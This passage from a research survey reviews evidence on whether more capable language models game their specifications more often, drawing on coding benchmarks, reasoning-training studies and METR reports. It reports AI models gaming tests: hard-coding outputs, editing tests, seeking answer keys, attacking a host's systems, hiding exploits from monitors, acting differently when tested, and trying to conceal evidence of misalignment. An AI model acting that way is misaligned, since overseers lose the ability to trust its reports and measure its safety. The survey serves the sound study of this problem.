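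Developers can make the separation harder by testing models in conditions closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with traditional tests of GPT-5.2, using three measures of whether the model recognised an evaluation. In the simulations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in the traditional tests. A policy like C could still exploit any remaining difference it could detect.

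## Whether more capable models game their specifications more often

Researchers measured specification gaming in many language models in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results. Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Rogero concludes that more capable models game their specifications in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they do so more often.

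Most of the studies compare commercial models that differ in size, data and training at once, so they can link gaming to capability but not to expressiveness. Only a few vary one of these factors at a time.

### How skill can produce both trends

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, which check each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows, and a hidden test may require both in one query. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

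All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by the general-knowledge exam MMLU, had smaller gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

An honest programmer of limited skill would also leave a gap, so these results may not mean that stronger models game less or that longer tasks lead to more gaming. Suppose every feature passes its own test but works alongside other features only 90% of the time. A hidden test that needs five features then passes 59% of the time, which leaves a gap of 41 points without any gaming. If the 90% rises to 98%, the gap falls to about 10 points.

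Most of the gap in SpecBench seems to be of this kind. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare. Features that failed to work together were much more common, especially in weaker models' programs. The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if agents had only been neglecting what nobody tested. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database, but rose by 25 points for a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They then tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, which nobody had optimised for this benchmark. Its gap was 14.5 points, almost entirely because the compiler accepted invalid programs.

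The clearest case of real gaming also involved a compiler. One agent wrote a program that compiled nothing and only stored the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the version with the stored outputs because it scored higher on the visible tests.

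An earlier study, included in the paper as an appendix, suggests that which models hack most often depends on the task. Three models tried to speed up pieces of code, and the study counted a result as hacking if the piece ran faster on its own but the full workload did not. The rate was 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. These rates also include honest failures, since speeding up one piece often doesn't speed up the full workload. On a set of scheduling and packing problems the order reversed, with Claude at 33.3%, Gemini at 43.3% and GPT at 55.7%, although those figures have wide margins of error.

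*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the opposite trend. They edited the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is a violation. Stronger models generally passed more often. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 76% of the large software tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Among Claude models, however, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

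In ImpossibleBench, a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. Suppose two models both try to cheat on 60% of the tasks. If the weaker one succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, their measured cheating rates are 18% and 54%. A lack of skill lowers measured gaming in ImpossibleBench but raises it in SpecBench, so the two trends could appear even if every model had the same tendency to game.

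In some of these tests, instructions had larger effects than the choice of model. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the large software tasks, letting models hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Instructions do not always help. Rogero reproduces results from June 2025 in which a model gamed the task in 80% of its attempts under the original prompt, and in 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended.

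### The effect of reasoning training

Gaming also changes when developers train an existing model further, which adds no parameters. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, three of which involve coding. In one setting, an assistant must complete several tasks, but the description of one task is missing. The assistant knows that an automatic check tests only whether each answer has the right format, and it games the check if it makes up an answer for the missing task. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

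The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems to produce the second. The second model gamed its specifications more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. (A rise from 10% to 27% would be a 170% increase.) The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models.

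Greater expressiveness cannot explain these increases, but greater skill may explain some of them, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the task with the missing description to game it. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The average rate rose in seven of the eight settings, and at least one of those seven must be multiple-choice, where gaming takes no more skill than picking an answer.

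In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as analysing server logs or training a small prediction model. The agents could find shortcuts in their working files, such as data meant only for the grader. The table shows seven of the 13 models. The hard versions of the tasks take more work to complete honestly, but the shortcuts are the same.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard (%) | Exploit rate, hard (%) |
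|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the standard exploit rate is only 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never used a shortcut on the standard tasks, while the other used one in more than a tenth of cases.

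The two DeepSeek models share a base model with 671 billion parameters, so the difference in how often they game must come from later training. Thaman takes the rise from 0.6% to 13.9% as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with gaming. But DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. Some of the difference may come from R1-Zero's lack of training on example answers. DeepSeek-R1, which had both kinds of training, gamed only 56% more than DeepSeek-V3 in experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, though on different tasks.

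The smallest rates in Thaman's results are approximate. Each of the four kinds of task had ten instances with six scored steps, plus some longer chains, so a single exploit would give a rate above 1%. Yet the reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 are 0.4% to 0.8% on each kind. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

Rogero describes a related experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers taught o3 what its users wanted and what its grader rewarded, then made the two conflict. The model increasingly followed the grader as training went on.

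### More reasoning and harder tasks

If reasoning training increases gaming, letting a trained model reason for longer might do the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six gamed more overall at high effort. If effort made no difference, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. But the effect is weak. The error bars overlap for three models, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with either level of effort.

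Reasoning helped in a different test. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games for studying agents, into text. Each game gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score of how well it did what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one square. GPT-5-mini settled into this loop, scoring 12.7 on the hidden measure at medium reasoning effort and 21.2 at high effort. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.4, while the version of the same model without extended reasoning scored −9.1.

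That last result is a failure but hardly gaming, because the model's visible reward was also poor, at −19.9. The prompts did not tell the agents the goal of the game. When the researchers told the weaker version to complete laps, its hidden score rose to 22.0. Reasoning probably helped in Boat Race because agents had to work out the goal. In most of the settings Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used, the prompt made the intended task clear, so extra reasoning was less useful for understanding the goal than for exploiting the loophole.

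Findings on the effect of difficulty also differ. All 13 of Thaman's models gamed more on the hard versions of the tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 steps with tools, compared with 12 on the standard versions. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easy tasks in ImpossibleBench. These results are compatible because the studies made different things difficult. Thaman made honest work longer but left the shortcut as easy as before. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, and on harder ones the agent must understand more code before it can cheat. Both results fit the idea that models game when gaming takes less work than the alternative.

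Developers can reduce gaming by making shortcuts harder to reach. In Thaman's experiments, restricting file access and checking each step more strictly reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Zhong and colleagues brought cheating close to zero by hiding the tests, but this also lowered performance on the original tasks.

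### Models of different sizes with the same training

Two studies each trained models of several sizes on the same flawed reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) rewarded coding models for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. It counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and less than 10% on the full set. After training, hacks made up 8%, 48% and 65% of solutions from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

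The researchers also gave each model a fixed set of hacks and asked it to judge whether each solution was correct, predict whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explain why. The smallest model did all three for 10% of the hacks, the middle one for 62% and the largest for 78%. These results suggest a threshold below which a model cannot understand the loopholes well enough to use them.

These results are the most direct evidence that size increases gaming, but the models seem to differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the assessment task is the one the paper gives elsewhere for the base version, while the 14-billion-parameter results match those of a version also trained to follow instructions. Such training raised the assessment score in all three model families tested, from 62% to 74% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it may account for part of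 the rise between 7 and 14 billion parameters. All the models also had the same training budget, so the smallest might have learned to hack with more training.

Understanding a loophole did not always lead a model to use it. The instruction-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had the highest assessment score, 82%, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-trained models.

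Çağatan and Zhao found little effect of size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward of several games. In one game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward penalises taking it only when a supervisor is watching, while the hidden score always does. Before training, the models played badly and scored the same on both measures. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of its three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but it is about 15 points for both.

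The game itself may limit the gap, because an agent that already takes the shortcut every time nobody is watching has little more to gain by gaming. The four commercial models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without further training had gaps of 13.5 to 17.1 points, which suggests they were close to this limit too. In Boat Race, the trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both found the back-and-forth loop, with visible rewards of about 22 and hidden scores near zero.

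The two studies probably disagree because their loopholes differ. Stepping back and forth over a square takes almost no skill, so even a small model finds that loophole. The loopholes in the coding tests require knowledge of how the testing software works. Size would then matter only until a model can find and carry out the exploit. Pan and colleagues' much smaller agents also fit this explanation, since some of them changed strategy abruptly as they grew.

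### Capability scores that include gaming

Comparisons between gaming and capability are also partly circular, because gaming raises many capability scores. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of a benchmark honestly, and one of them also passes 30% of the remaining tasks by gaming them, without anyone noticing. It scores 58%, so it appears more capable than the other model, and a later check would show that it also games more.

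METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

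| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A similar problem affects SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The review classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed the benchmark more, but that GPT models did not follow this pattern.

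How often a model games its specification can depend more on the tasks than on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, according to Rogero's account of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A METR progress report (2026) notes that agents can now complete some tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. The difference between the two models' results is consistent with Thaman's finding that models which behave well on standard tasks may start to game when honest work becomes hard.

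The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study | What varied | Effect on gaming | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Model, ranked by MMLU | Smaller gap for stronger models | The gap includes honest failures |
| Zhao and colleagues | Length of program | 27 points more at the 90th percentile per tenfold increase | Long programs are harder to get right |
| Zhong and colleagues | Model | Higher for stronger models, except newer Claude models | Successful cheating takes skill |
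| Thaman | Model | Correlation of 0.26 with tasks solved | Training differs between developers |
| Thaman | Later training of one base model | From 0.6% to 13.9% | One model skipped ordinary fine-tuning |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning training | Up by 32% to 170% in four pairs | Some original models were too weak to game |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Reasoning effort | Higher in six of six models | Direction differs between settings |
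| Beigi and colleagues | Parameters, 1.5 to 14 billion | 8%, 48% and 65% | The versions compared may differ in earlier training |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Parameters, 1.5 to 14 billion | Gap at every size, about 15 points at the two largest | The game limits the gap |
| METR | Model | Highest detected rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Depends on prompts and on detection |

The evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning increases gaming is more consistent than the evidence that model size does. In all five before-and-after comparisons, models gamed their specifications more after this training, although the comparisons come from two studies that both include the DeepSeek family. Of the two studies that varied size directly, one found a large increase in gaming and the other found no measurable increase.

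### Frequency, sophistication and severity

A gaming rate gives a harmless trick and a serious attack the same weight. A model that games half its tasks by adding a special case to a program may do less damage than a model that games one in a thousand by breaking into another company's servers.

More capable models can carry out more complicated exploits. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, each in more than 14% of their successful cheating runs on the tasks with contradictory tests. Some were elaborate, such as making a program return different answers when a test calls it twice with the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly used the simplest method, editing the tests. Capability alone does not explain this difference, since Claude Opus 4.1 was among the stronger models.

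Rogero lists a series of increasingly complex incidents from 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key online, succeeding in 2 of 18 documented attempts. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The list is good evidence that models can now do such things, but not of how often they do. Newer agents also have more opportunities to cheat than older ones, because their tasks are longer and they have more access to the internet.

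Serious cases also occur outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which the research organisation Transluce looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions included behaviour that Transluce rated as flagrant or highly consequential.

Measured rates of gaming become less reliable as the methods of gaming become more sophisticated. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in transcripts where every success was known to be a violation. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the large software tasks. One monitor missed a case in which the agent had justified its change as a way to keep older software working. A stronger model that games as often as a weaker one but hides it better would therefore appear to game less.

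A model's written reasoning helps detect exploits, but not always. Among models that show their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the exploits. Many of these justifications presented the exploit as an efficient way to finish the task. A monitor that relied on explicit justifications would miss the other 28%.

### Models that recognise a test

Measured rates can also be wrong if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, g its gaming rate on the tests it does not recognise, and r its rate on those it does. The measured rate is

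$$m=(1-a)\,g+a\,r.$$

Suppose g is 20%, the same as in ordinary use, and r is 2% because the model behaves carefully in tests it recognises. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured rate is 18.2%. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 5.6%, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. The measured rate can also be too high. If the model treats cheating on a test as harmless, r might be 50%, and recognising 80% of the tests would raise the measured rate to 44%.

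None of these studies measures test recognition across models that differ only in size, so they cannot show whether greater expressiveness makes this problem worse. Nayan and colleagues compared open-weight models and attributed the ability to recognise tests mainly to training.

Researchers often estimate how often a model recognises a test by counting how often its output mentions that it might be in one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found such statements very rarely and treat their count as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without this appearing in its output, and developers often hide part of its reasoning. Similarly, Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the understanding of exploits that their models showed under direct questioning did not appear in the models' written reasoning.

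Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This drop is hard to interpret, because the model may recognise fewer tests or may mention them less often when it does. The second explanation is at least plausible, because METR observed substantial situational awareness in the same model, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

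METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR already include attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment.

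A low hack rate may also reflect the current reward more than any lasting change in the model. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking 40% of its tasks and switched its reward to the complete tests. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the model's ability to explain the loopholes hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests, the hack rate climbed back to 25% within 22 training steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to reach that level the first time.
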